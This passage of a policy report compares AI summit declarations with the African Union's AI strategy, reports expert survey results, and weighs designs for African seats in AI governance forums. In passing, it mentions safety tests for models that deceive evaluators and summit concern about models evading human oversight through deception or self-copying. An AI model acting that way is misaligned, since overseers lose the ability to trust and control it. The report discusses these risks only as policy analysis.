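| Skills | Digital literacy | General capacity building | Education, retraining, joint talent development | Talent and training | A full section |
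| Labour | Training only | In passing | Retraining, workers' rights | Observatories on AI and jobs | Retraining only |
| Energy and environment | Climate as a use for AI | Climate as a use for AI | AI's own energy use | Observatory on AI's energy use | Energy-efficient systems |
| African signatories | None (G7 text) | 3 of 28 | 3 of 27 | 7 of 58 | 12 of 90 |

The two texts from 2023 have little on most of these subjects. They treat climate change as a problem AI might help solve but don't mention the electricity AI consumes. They do mention development. The Bletchley signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, and the opening paragraph of their declaration, published by the UK government, refers to "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation".

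Coverage is much wider from Seoul onwards, but it does not grow steadily. Languages are the clearest case. When African ministers endorsed the African Union's strategy in 2024, the Union's commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid said that AI systems should reflect "our diversity, languages, culture, history", according to a Union press release. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued a few weeks earlier, says that safety tests need to consider linguistic diversity and that AI should reflect it from design through to use. In the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), linguistic diversity is one item in a list that also includes consumer protection and intellectual property. The New Delhi declaration does not mention languages or contain the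 word "data".

All five texts include something on skills, but even there none mentions keeping trained specialists from emigrating. This is an African concern that matters much less to a country that receives such specialists.

This comparison has limits. The African strategy is more than 60 pages long and most of the other texts run to a few pages, so some gaps were inevitable. The Hiroshima code addresses companies, so it would not be expected to cover government tasks such as planning schools. The code, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul statement all predate the strategy, so their drafters could not have taken it into account, and the table shows only whether they shared its concerns.

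### Computing power, word by word

The wording on computing power shows how much detail a priority can lose between an African text and a summit text. The African Union's strategy says that universities and research institutions in most African countries lack powerful computers with advanced graphics processors. Researchers could connect to machines abroad, but low bandwidth and rules on where data may be kept make this difficult. The strategy concludes that it is "important to invest in compute resources".

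The AI Action Summit statement from Paris reduces the subject to one word, "compute", among the areas in which the nine founders of the public-interest AI initiative, three of them African, promised technical assistance and capacity building. It does identify who will act and on what, but it gives no amount or deadline.

The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has a section on "democratizing AI resources" but never mentions computing power by name. The signatories recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", wording that would cover both a cluster of graphics processors and a free piece of software. The signatories then "take note" of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on spreading AI, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

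African governments' own strategy has a sharper diagnosis than the New Delhi declaration, but its commitments are not much stronger. Its actions on computing are to support research on what infrastructure Africa needs and to hold forums that encourage investment, and they have no budget either. Vague promises are therefore weak evidence of African absence, since governments make them in African meetings too.

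### What 348 experts worried about

The advisory body had another reason to think that wider representation would change agendas. From 13 to 25 May 2024, the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries about the harms they expected over the next 18 months. The office invited its own contacts and the advisory body's, then added people through referrals and regional networks, especially from regions often left out of such discussions. Half of the respondents (175) were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, and 67 were African.

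The experts rated their concern from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). African experts had the highest overall average of any region, at 4.26, compared with 3.93 for the Western group. Experts from Asia and the Pacific averaged 3.79, so concern was not higher in every region outside the West.

The office also asked about 14 kinds of harm. Non-Western experts as a whole were more worried than Western ones about 12 of them. The largest differences were on inaccurate information from AI in critical fields (0.35 points), unintended autonomous actions by AI systems (0.34) and companies using AI in ways that harm customers (0.29). Western experts were more worried about damage to information integrity, by 0.15. The African averages, which the United Nations gives in an annex, differ more sharply from the Western ones on several harms:

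| Harm | Western average | African average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 3.53 | 4.03 | +0.50 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 3.79 | 4.24 | +0.45 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.45 | +0.42 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 2.95 | 3.32 | +0.37 |
| Environmental harm | 3.51 | 3.87 | +0.36 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 4.06 | 4.29 | +0.23 |
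| Harm to workers | 3.36 | 3.58 | +0.22 |
| Damage to information integrity | 4.28 | 4.23 | −0.05 |

African experts were more worried than Western experts about almost all of the 14 harms, but the two groups ranked them in nearly the same order. The rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. African experts ranked armed conflict first and discrimination third, while Western experts ranked them third and sixth. Both groups put unintended autonomous actions and unplanned interactions between AI systems at the bottom. If a forum set its agenda by how experts rank the harms, replacing Western experts with African ones would change the agenda only a little.

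The survey also cannot show what African governments would have asked for. The experts answered in a personal capacity, and only about a fifth of those from outside the West worked in the public sector. They were not a random sample, so nobody can calculate how far 67 people with links to UN networks differ from African experts in general. A government that fears discrimination by AI may still give priority to attracting a data centre, and the survey did not cover that trade-off.

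### The missing topics

The advisory body gave five examples of topics that are priorities for certain regions but had little place on the main agendas:

- rules for AI training data
- access to computing power
- AI capacity building
- discrimination against marginalised groups
- the use of AI in armed conflict

It cited the survey in support. The survey best supports the last two examples, both of which African experts rated more than 0.4 points higher than Western experts did. The survey had no question about training data, computing power or capacity building. The closest question was about inequality from unequal control of AI, which non-Western experts as a whole rated only 0.08 points higher than Western experts did.

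Since 2024 the first three topics have received more coverage. Paris covered all three, though on data it only supported projects and did not set rules. New Delhi covered capacity building and, loosely, access to computing. Coverage of the other two has been weaker. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions discrimination, although the Hiroshima code listed it among the risks that developers should assess. The Paris statement refers to human rights and gender equality, but the New Delhi declaration, which has the largest number of African signatories, does not mention human rights.

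The summits deliberately left out armed conflict. A note at the start of the Paris statement limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This may be a reasonable division of labour, because governments discuss autonomous weapons at the UN, where 120 states had supported a new treaty by 2024. But it does not fully meet the African concern, because the African Union's strategy describes African participation in those military discussions as limited too. The strategy proposes an expert group on AI, peace and security.

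### The dispute over what AI safety covers

Critics also object to the summits' definition of "safety". Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from an AI system's capabilities, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use it on particular people. AI safety institutes mostly test for model risks, such as a model deceiving evaluators or helping someone make a biological weapon. A model can pass all those tests and still do harm in a country where it fails in the local language or where nobody can challenge its decisions.

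Orembo's explanation is that familiar safeguards depend on other institutions. A transparency report can protect people if a regulator, a court or a newspaper acts on what the company discloses. Where those institutions are weak, the same report can have no effect. Orembo's examples include a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse and an automated welfare system with no appeal. They are plausible, but Orembo gives no places or numbers. The most concrete case comes from the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Its preliminary report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, described machine translations that had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

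*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* names more cases, but the evidence for them is uneven. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. Ugandan police claimed that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear the police will use the cameras against the opposition. The evidence from Zimbabwe also consists of activists' fears, in this case about cameras in Bulawayo. The paper also describes deepfakes that worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war, and AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election. It supports the Kenyan example with a BBC article on false claims about academic qualifications, whose title does not mention AI.

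These cases show that such harms occur in Africa or could easily do so, but not how common they are or whether a summit with more African members would have dealt with them. The paper also found that only 26.8 per cent of the states it measured had any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Governments that do no such work domestically may not press for it in international forums.

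The main reply to these critics is that severe risks from advanced AI are global and need no regional definition. If a model helped a terrorist group produce a pathogen, the disease could reach Lusaka as well as London. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda accepted this reasoning at the AI Seoul Summit, where their ministers joined others in recognising that severe risks could come from models that help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves. The African Union's strategy also describes AI risks as "shared globally", and it takes its list of security threats from a British government paper. In the survey, African experts were more worried than Western ones about unintended autonomous actions.

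The critics accept much of this. Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes the risks as universal, though unequal in their effects. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the agenda, had also co-written a 2024 paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The agenda borrows its risk categories (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks) from the international scientific report that grew out of Bletchley. Abungu and the other co-authors therefore largely share the summit governments' definition of AI risk, but they dispute how much of the testing and money goes to each part of it.

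On that narrower question the critics have the better case. Every country benefits from one competent test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. But a test of medical translation into Bemba, a Zambian language, helps few people outside the region, so institutes elsewhere have little reason to pay for it. The two kinds of risk also overlap. In the joint tests that Kenya took part in, agents behaved safely less often in Kiswahili than in English, so a safeguard against a global risk such as fraud may be weaker in an African language. Still, it is unclear whether work on frontier risks takes resources away from work on deployment. Settling that would require figures on how the institutes divide their budgets, which neither Orembo nor the African agenda provides.

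### The host's aims or African presence

The agendas widened as African participation grew, which seems to support the advisory body's view. But Africa's share of signatories rose by less than three percentage points between Bletchley and New Delhi, a small increase compared with the large shift in subject matter.

The hosts' aims changed much more. Britain said it convened the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". South Korea and Britain then made safety, innovation and inclusivity the priorities for the Seoul summit. The Paris statement made closing digital divides one of its main aims. India organised its declaration around seven "Chakras" and three "Sutras", opened it with an Indian motto about welfare for all, and gave whole sections to economic growth and access to AI.

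Two comparisons between summits suggest that the hosts better explain what the statements covered. In the first, the same three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, but the Seoul statement added access to AI resources, languages, workers' retraining and AI's energy use. A rise in the number of African governments therefore cannot explain the additions. The three countries may have pressed harder at Seoul, or found the new co-host more receptive, but the statement does not record who proposed what.

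The second comparison is between Paris and New Delhi. More African states signed in New Delhi, but the text there leaves out training data, languages, the observatories on AI and jobs, and the African Union's strategy, all of which the Paris statement mentions. If the number of African signatories determined the content, New Delhi should have had more on these subjects than Paris. The Paris statement might name the African Union's strategy because the African Union Commission signed in Paris and not in New Delhi, but it also names the G7 and the G20, which did not sign it.

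Neither comparison rules out African influence, because a count of signatures does not measure how much work each government did. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital, and the New Delhi section on that subject includes vocational training and the training of public officials, both of which are in the African Union's strategy. India has its own reasons to care about skills, however, so the overlap may not be due to African influence.

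African governments may also influence a text without proposing any of its wording. A host that wants many signatures has a reason to include subjects African governments care about and leave out demands they might refuse. The host's aims and African presence are then not really rival explanations, because the host is responding to governments it hopes to attract. But this influence is weak, and it probably secures a mention of development more easily than a promise of money.

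Giving every African state a vote would not remove the difficulty. All 54 have a vote in the UN General Assembly, which in 2024 adopted a resolution on AI capacity building, one of the advisory body's missing topics. But China proposed the resolution, so a powerful state still chose the subject, though African votes may have helped make it worth raising.

Researchers could best separate the explanations by comparing successive drafts. If the first Seoul draft mentioned languages before any government had commented, the hosts deserve most of the credit. If languages appeared only after Kenya or Nigeria sent comments, African participation mattered. Interviews with the negotiators could help where no drafts survive, though officials from both sides have an incentive to exaggerate their own part. Researchers could also compare the New Delhi working groups, checking whether the text on human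 capital moved further toward African proposals than the text from groups without an African co-chair.

The Geneva summit in June 2027 is a chance to test for African influence using criteria set in advance. The African group at the May 2026 workshop made requests about data and computing power, neither of which the New Delhi declaration mentions by name. If both appear in the Geneva text but not in Swiss drafts from before the workshop, that would be better evidence of African influence than anything from the first four summits. If both were already in the Swiss plans before the workshop, the host's own priorities would again be the simpler explanation.

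## Proposals for permanent and rotating seats

Most African governments can enter these forums only when a host invites them or every existing member agrees. Anyone proposing to change this has to answer the argument that the forums work because they are small, which is a much stronger objection to adding fifty seats than to adding one.

### The case for opening the forums

In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, published on the blog of the British research centre GovAI shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan gives five reasons for rich countries to include the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. AI capabilities spread, Adan argues, so rules will eventually need the cooperation of many more states. If one country fails to stop the publication of an AI tool for designing biological weapons, every other country is at risk. Governments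 that take part from the start are also more likely to stay committed, and they can object to a framing before it becomes hard to change. Those left out may move towards a rival coalition, and China had just announced an AI study group within BRICS, which includes South Africa. Developing countries also have expertise of their own, for instance from labelling data for AI companies. Adan also considers it unethical to exclude most of the world from decisions that affect it.

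Adan cites two failed agreements as warnings: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011. In Adan's view, both seem to have faltered because they excluded other countries and so lost their trust. The examples are weaker than they look because opposition inside rich countries did much to defeat both agreements. France pulled out of the investment talks, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement.

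The 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body takes a more gradual view. It calls selective membership "understandable at an early stage", while governments are still experimenting and competing over norms. Later, it argues, a small membership starts to undermine the group's own goals, such as compatible rules and a shared understanding of the science. It also argues that if governments agree on red lines for AI, they can enforce them only if the whole world accepts them.

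The report gives no end point for the early stage. The OECD Principles are now seven years old and the Hiroshima code is three, so it is hard to call either an experiment. But governments have only recently begun to negotiate over access to the most advanced models, and a defender of small groups could argue that each new problem has its own early stage.

### The case for small groups

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend the present arrangement at length in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They describe the G7 as an incubator. Japan proposed a study of AI to the other G7 members in 2016, which led to the OECD's 2019 Principles, and the Hiroshima code later spread from the G7 in a similar way. They think it logical for such work to start in the G7, whose members have legal authority over many of the leading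 companies, already agree on much and can pay for expert staff. They warn that a larger body could get stuck in bureaucracy and great-power rivalry.

CSIS's *Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI* reports that officials who had worked on the European Union's AI Act, the American executive order on AI and Japan's guidelines said privately that the 2023 G7 talks had helped their work at home. They had come to know their counterparts and had begun to settle common definitions. Officials tend to speak well of meetings they attended, but such informal contact is probably easier among seven governments than among the UN's 193 members.

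The argument based on legal authority over AI developers is strong for some purposes, since only the United States can order an American company to submit a model for testing. But it does not explain the actual membership of these groups. China is outside the G7 although it is home to several leading developers, and most of the ten countries in the leaders' group at Bletchley had no company in that session.

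Defenders of small groups can reply to Adan that other states are free to join later, as many did with the global minimum tax on companies. Adan mentions this tax, which began in the OECD and G20 and expanded to more than 130 countries. Critics can answer that latecomers get a finished text, so a small group can agree quickly and still fail to bring in countries it hoped would join. Kenya and Nigeria did not join the 2021 tax deal, and African governments then pressed for a tax convention at the UN, where they could help write the terms.

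The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Adan accepts that rich countries and great powers sometimes need to talk among themselves, and Kerry and colleagues want G7 results to reach more governments and poorer countries to have better access to the bodies that write technical standards. They disagree about whether outsiders should join before or after the drafting. Speed is a good reason to keep 54 African delegations out of a drafting session but a poor reason to exclude one delegate from the African Union (AU), since the European Union already attends the G7 alongside its own member states.

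### Six designs for an African seat

Few published proposals name both a forum and a seat. CSIS recommends regular talks between the G7 and the AU, online or in person, and suggests that G7 officials visit the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, but it does not ask for a seat. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, in a 2026 submission to the UN, asks for travel funding and for working sessions in African cities. The table extends these ideas to the OECD, G7 and summit forums, and marks any design not found in these sources as an illustration.

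| Design | Origin | Who picks the delegate | Who pays | Powers | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing AU seat in the G7's AI work | Illustration; CSIS proposes regular talks | The AU | The AU | Comment on drafts; a veto only if the G7 grants one | All seven members agree to a permanent invitation |
| AU membership of GPAI | Illustration | The AU | The AU, EUR 20,000 a year | An equal part in consensus | Members accept a second regional organisation |
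| Rotating African state in GPAI | Illustration | African governments | The state in the seat | The same, for one term | A new category of temporary member |
| Five regional seats at the summits | Illustration | The states of each region | Each state, or the host | Attend and comment; no veto | Hosts sign a lasting agreement |
| African host or co-chair | Illustration; the Observatory wants UN sessions in Africa | The host government | The host and its partners | Control of agenda, guest list and first draft | Current hosts agree; no written rule exists |
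| Funded observers | Illustration; the Observatory wants travel money for the UN Dialogue | The AU or a regional network | Richer members or the host | Speak, not decide | In GPAI, consensus and a new budget line |

#### The African Union at the G7

The European Union's place in the G7 is the obvious precedent for an African Union (AU) seat. G7 members would have to concede less if the seat covered only the Hiroshima process and not leaders' meetings. The AU could start by joining the officials who prepare the texts, since it would gain little from seeing drafts only when leaders were about to adopt them.

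Kerry and colleagues wrote in February 2025 as though the AU already took part in the G7, and called this a significant step. Four months later, Canada held its summit without inviting the AU's chair. A permanent invitation would prevent such omissions only as long as every presidency chose to honour it, because the G7 has no charter to bind future hosts.

#### GPAI

The European Union is a member of GPAI, so a regional organisation can belong. The AU would also have to adhere to the OECD AI Principles, which is harder because apparently only Egypt, among its 55 members, has formally accepted them. Some governments might object to endorsing rich countries' principles two years after adopting a continental strategy of their own.

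If a GPAI seat rotated among African states, each new holder would have to qualify separately. If Ghana followed Zambia, for example, it would first have to adhere, and under the present rules all the other members would have to approve it. GPAI could avoid this by letting African governments choose who holds the seat, but its members would then lose control over admission, which they tightened in 2024. African Union membership looks more workable because GPAI would need to decide only once.

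A smaller reform would be to bring back a reserved seat for a developing country on GPAI's steering body. This would do little to widen African participation for now, because Senegal is the only African member that could fill the seat.

#### Hosting and co-chairing

A host has more power than the holder of any other position in the table, but only for one summit. South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit together, so an African government could also share the work and cost with a more experienced partner. Rwanda managed a large AI summit in Kigali in 2025, so the main obstacle is that other governments also want to host the summits after Geneva. It would be easier for a host to accept an African government as co-chair of a preparatory group, a role Rwanda held for New Delhi, and this arrangement could start in 2027.

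An African host would also decide which other Africans to invite. Rwanda or Kenya could invite many delegates from across the continent, or could use the summit mainly to attract investment to Kigali or Nairobi. Hosting therefore gives one African state a great deal of influence without guaranteeing any to the other 53.

#### Paying for observers

Paying for observers to attend is the cheapest design and the weakest. The Observatory argues that self-funded participation favours well-established organisations. Small ministries also struggle to afford it. A host that pays may get a say over who travels. To avoid this, the AU or a network of African institutions could choose the observers, and the sponsor would only cover their costs.

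The Observatory also asks the UN Dialogue to track and publish whose contributions shaped its final decisions. This would be useful in any of the forums and would cost very little. African governments could use the record to see whether their comments had any effect before spending money on a permanent seat.

### How long 54 states would wait

If the summits reserved five seats for Africa, one for each AU region, and each state held its region's seat for two years, the 54 states would share the seats at an average of 10.8 states per seat. On average, a full rotation would take 21.6 years, and a state leaving its seat would wait 19.6 years for its next turn.

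The regions differ in size, so the real waits would vary a great deal.

| AU region | UN member states | Full rotation | Wait between terms | Average wait for a first term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 6 | 12 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Central | 9 | 18 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| Southern | 10 | 20 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| Eastern | 14 | 28 years | 26 years | 13 years |
| Western | 15 | 30 years | 28 years | 14 years |

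If the rotation began in 2028, the last West African state would take its first seat in 2056. African states would wait an average of nearly 11 years for a first term. These figures cover the UN's 54 African members and exclude the Sahrawi Republic, which belongs to the AU's northern region but not to the UN.

One-year terms would halve the time a full rotation takes, but each delegate would leave after a single annual summit. Kenya and Rwanda, the two African governments that have signed every summit text, are both in the eastern region, so strict rotation would keep at least one of them out of the regional seats at any time. A region could instead re-elect a state that did the job well, which would preserve experience, but states such as Burundi or Guinea-Bissau might never serve.

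The five reserved places must also be a minimum. Three African states signed at Bletchley, so five places would have been an improvement there. But twelve signed at New Delhi, and a host that treated five as the maximum would have cut that number by more than half.

A permanent AU seat would give all the AU's members a representative from the first day, whatever their size. But 55 governments would have to agree on the delegate's instructions. The AU's 2024 strategy settles broad aims, such as more computing power and support for African languages, but it does not settle every question in a summit draft, such as whether companies should have to stop developing a model above some level of risk. Morocco, which stresses risk, and Zambia, which stresses development, could reasonably give different answers. If the members could not agree before the deadline, the delegate would have to stay silent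 or speak only in generalities.

Autonomous weapons are an especially awkward subject for a joint position. In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) write that African policymakers are worried about these weapons but mostly debate them in private. The brief recommends that the AU take part in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, one of the few published proposals to bring the AU into a specific negotiation.

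Tombe and Kilungu also describe governments as a source of harm from AI. They accuse the Kenyan state of promoting its position with AI-generated content during the 2024 protests over a tax bill. They also describe an AI-made video, shared by a former Ethiopian minister, that urged Ethiopia to acquire an Eritrean port. The AU's member governments would write its instructions, and they may agree more readily to demand computing power from abroad than to accept limits on their own surveillance or propaganda.

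The two designs could be combined, with the AU holding a permanent seat and African states taking turns in a second. Similarly, France and the European Union both belong to the network that tests AI models. The G20 has had a similar arrangement for Africa since 2023, when the AU joined South Africa as a member.

### The African Union in the G20

South Africa was a founding member of the G20 in 1999 and for 24 years was its only African member. APRI's *Symbolism to Transformation* concludes that Africa's relationship with the group produced no significant initiatives in that time. This is a little harsh, since Germany launched an investment programme for African countries, the Compact with Africa, when it chaired the G20 in 2017. Critics quoted by APRI blame the poor record on the lack of a voice for the whole continent, and the AU's admission in 2023 was meant to provide one.

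According to the Wilson Center, AU members soon agreed at a summit on six priorities for the seat, including debt restructuring, food production and fairer credit ratings. AI was not among them. A seat in the G7's AI work would need a separate and more technical mandate.

#### South Africa loses its invitation

The United States boycotted the G20 summit that South Africa hosted in Johannesburg in November 2025. Days later, President Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami (Fortune, 2025). The United States took over the presidency on 1 December. South Africa was still a member, but the United States left it out of the first meeting of sherpas, the officials who prepare the summit. It also removed South Africa's agenda and the Johannesburg declaration from the G20 website. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he would ask Trump to reconsider,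 but according to the Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, it was unlikely that any member would stay away in protest.

Eleven months later the United States still omitted South Africa from its G20 guest list and included Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). South Africa's ambassador in Washington said his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the 2027 host, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

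The presidents of Nigeria and Kenya, which are not G20 members, are due at the summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December as Trump's guests. A third African president might have attended if South Africa had kept its place. Africa Intelligence's *Trump extends invitations to Tinubu and Ruto for G20 in Florida* (2026) reports that both guests hope to raise bilateral matters with Trump. Both therefore have reason to stay on good terms with him.

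South Africa's experience in the G20 weakens the case for any seat based on custom. The country had held a standing place for 26 years when one chair was able to suspend its participation over a bilateral dispute. The G20, like the G7 and the AI summits, has no treaty that a member could invoke. A state in a rotating African seat would be just as vulnerable to suspension, and its region could lose its whole turn if a dispute arose during the two-year term. The rules for such a seat should therefore let the region send a substitute.

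#### The AU keeps its place

The AU remained in the G20 throughout, as the only African member taking part. This may be because a chair finds it harder to exclude an organisation of 55 states than a single government. But Washington may simply have had no dispute with the AU, so one year is weak evidence for the first explanation.

In April 2026 the AU held a retreat in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, to align African positions and write a plan for the year. South Africa, though excluded, helped the AU organise meetings and frame its contributions. *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?*, published by the South African research institute ISS, praises the coordination but finds that the AU has apparently not published the plan. Without it, outsiders cannot compare what the AU asked for with what it got.

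The American agenda gave it little scope to act. South Africa had chaired about 130 official meetings in 2025, including 25 for ministers. The American programme had only four ministerial meetings and dropped nearly all of South Africa's proposals on poverty, debt and the cost of borrowing. When finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, around the start of September, the only item on development was a renewed commitment to an existing scheme for restructuring unaffordable debt.

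China refused to support four paragraphs of the Asheville text, so the meeting ended with a chair's statement instead of an agreed communiqué. Every other member, including the AU, accepted the whole text. This matters for the design of an AI seat because it shows that a single member could deny the chair a consensus. The AU had the same power but did not use it. ISS concedes that the AU may have agreed with much of the text, for example on fair treatment of creditors. But a delegation with an unpublished mandate and few allies will rarely want to refuse a text, even after another member has done so.

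An earlier ISS analysis reported a related fear among European analysts that the AU could lend legitimacy to decisions it had not shaped. The same could happen in the Hiroshima process if the AU had a seat, because the G7 could then present its code as having African support even if the AU had changed nothing in it. The AU could protect itself by publishing its requests before each meeting and reporting afterwards which had not been met.

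### The UN's scientific panel

The UN offers two further models, both based on the advisory body's recommendations. The General Assembly created them by consensus in a single resolution in August 2025. One is a 40-member scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for all member states.

Panel members do not represent governments. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in an open call. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, weighing expertise, region, gender and level of development, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No country may have more than two nationals on the panel.

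Eight of the 40 people on the list published by IISD, a Canadian research institute, are African, with one each from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Their 20 per cent share is slightly above Africa's share of the world's population (19 per cent) and below its share of UN members (28 per cent), which would have meant 11 places. Both gaps are small compared with those at the OECD or GPAI. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda have not signed any of the four AI summit texts, so the open call reached countries that the summits had missed.

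The panel shows that a selection process can bring in Africans without a fixed quota or a rotation. However, its members advise and do not negotiate. The United Nations describes the panel's reports as "non-prescriptive", and a Ugandan scientist on the panel cannot make commitments on Uganda's behalf or take instructions from its government. GPAI's expert community or a summit's advisory group could easily copy the method, but it would not replace a government seat in a negotiation.

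The United States opposed the panel. When the Assembly came to appoint the members on 12 February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" AI. Uruguay, replying for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote and said that developing countries need a fair part in shaping AI's future.

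The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian expert. The United States' opposition matters because most of the leading AI companies are based there, and the panel needs information from them to do its work well.

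### The Global Dialogue

Every UN member may take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so no host can exclude any of the 54 African states. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. The United Nations says the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

In *From Dialogue to Action*, an account of the Geneva meeting, the Tanzanian participant Magabe (2026) welcomes the range of people there but argues that inclusion also requires African and other underrepresented voices to help set the agenda instead of responding to it. The first co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, so no African government led the discussion even in a universal forum. An African co-chair for a later session would be a modest request, and African states could support it with their votes.

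Two days is also very little time for 193 governments, along with companies and civil society. If each government spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would last 16 hours. The African Observatory on Responsible AI suggests that states bring regional positions based on consultations at home. One statement backed by 54 African governments would probably have more influence than 54 short ones, but the governments would have to agree on a common position, as they would for an AU seat.

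### African bodies that could support a delegate

A delegate needs people who can read a draft quickly, test a technical claim and consult governments. The Africa AI Council is the most advanced candidate to provide this support. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the Council, and leaders endorsed it at the Kigali summit in April 2025. A month later, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reported that the Council's agenda was still not public and that the Council would probably focus on economic growth and avoid heavy regulation.

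The Council was active by 2026. The Observatory reports that it brings together officials who are often absent from discussions of technology, and asks the UN to mobilise investment for the Council. There is no sign that African governments have authorised the Council to speak for the continent. Smart Africa has 15 fewer members than the AU, so if the Council filled a seat, some states would be unrepresented unless the AU gave it a mandate.

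Wiaterek and colleagues propose that the Council set up two bodies for AI safety. A temporary group of experts would draft a common African position and could represent the Council in international forums. A permanent regional task force would then check models used in Africa against safety standards, study local harms and help countries build their own units. The task force would resemble a regional safety institute, and pooling makes sense because few African governments could afford to staff one alone. Neither body appears to exist yet.

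Wiaterek and colleagues justify the plan partly by Africa's exclusion from the international network of AI safety institutes, although Kenya has been a member since the network began. Still, a regional team could supply Kenya with tests in Hausa or Amharic that its own staff cannot write. That would increase African influence in the network faster than campaigning for a second African seat.

The main doubt about any of these bodies is whether it would stay funded. According to the Observatory, African initiatives on AI governance often start from nothing, grow, run out of funds and collapse, and the next one does the same. A permanent seat would be of little use if the team supporting it disbanded when a three-year grant ended. The Observatory would prefer to strengthen existing institutions such as Smart Africa and AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, though it does not rule out a new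 one.

### Putting the effort into the UN instead

African governments could also decide that seats in rich countries' forums are not worth the effort. They already have 54 votes at the UN and can attend without anyone's permission. A foreign ministry with two people working on AI cannot follow the OECD, GPAI, the Friends Group, the summits and the UN at once, and seeking admission to GPAI would take time away from work on a General Assembly resolution.

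Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* comes closest to this view. The South African think tank sees the Dialogue as a chance to shape the global agenda and develop norms if African delegations arrive with a coordinated position and insist on the AU's strategy as their reference point. It warns that African states will otherwise keep negotiating one by one with larger powers, but it does not tell governments to leave the smaller forums.

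The main objection is that the UN has little power over AI companies. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and the United States rejects its mandate. The companies report to the OECD under the G7's code, and governments test their models outside the UN system. Kerry and colleagues expect cooperation at the UN to stay shallow while the United States and China compete, because a wider membership has less in common. If they are right, others could settle the rules for advanced models outside the UN, even if African states won every vote there.

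The small forums have not bound the companies either, since the Hiroshima code is also voluntary. Their advantage is the information and contacts they provide, which matter most for a few subjects, such as model testing and access to advanced systems. On subjects that depend on public money or broad political support, including computing power, skills and autonomous weapons, African governments have more leverage at the UN because they can propose their own texts there.

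National policy limits what either route can achieve. Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance is necessary but not sufficient, because people experience AI's harms locally and need a regulator or court at home that can act. Research ICT Africa likewise wants independent oversight bodies in each country.

The AU also has less need than a small ministry to choose between the UN and the small forums. The Geneva summit and the second UN Dialogue both take place in 2027, and the AU could present a single African position at both, for example on access to computing power. It can start writing that position without a new seat in any forum.
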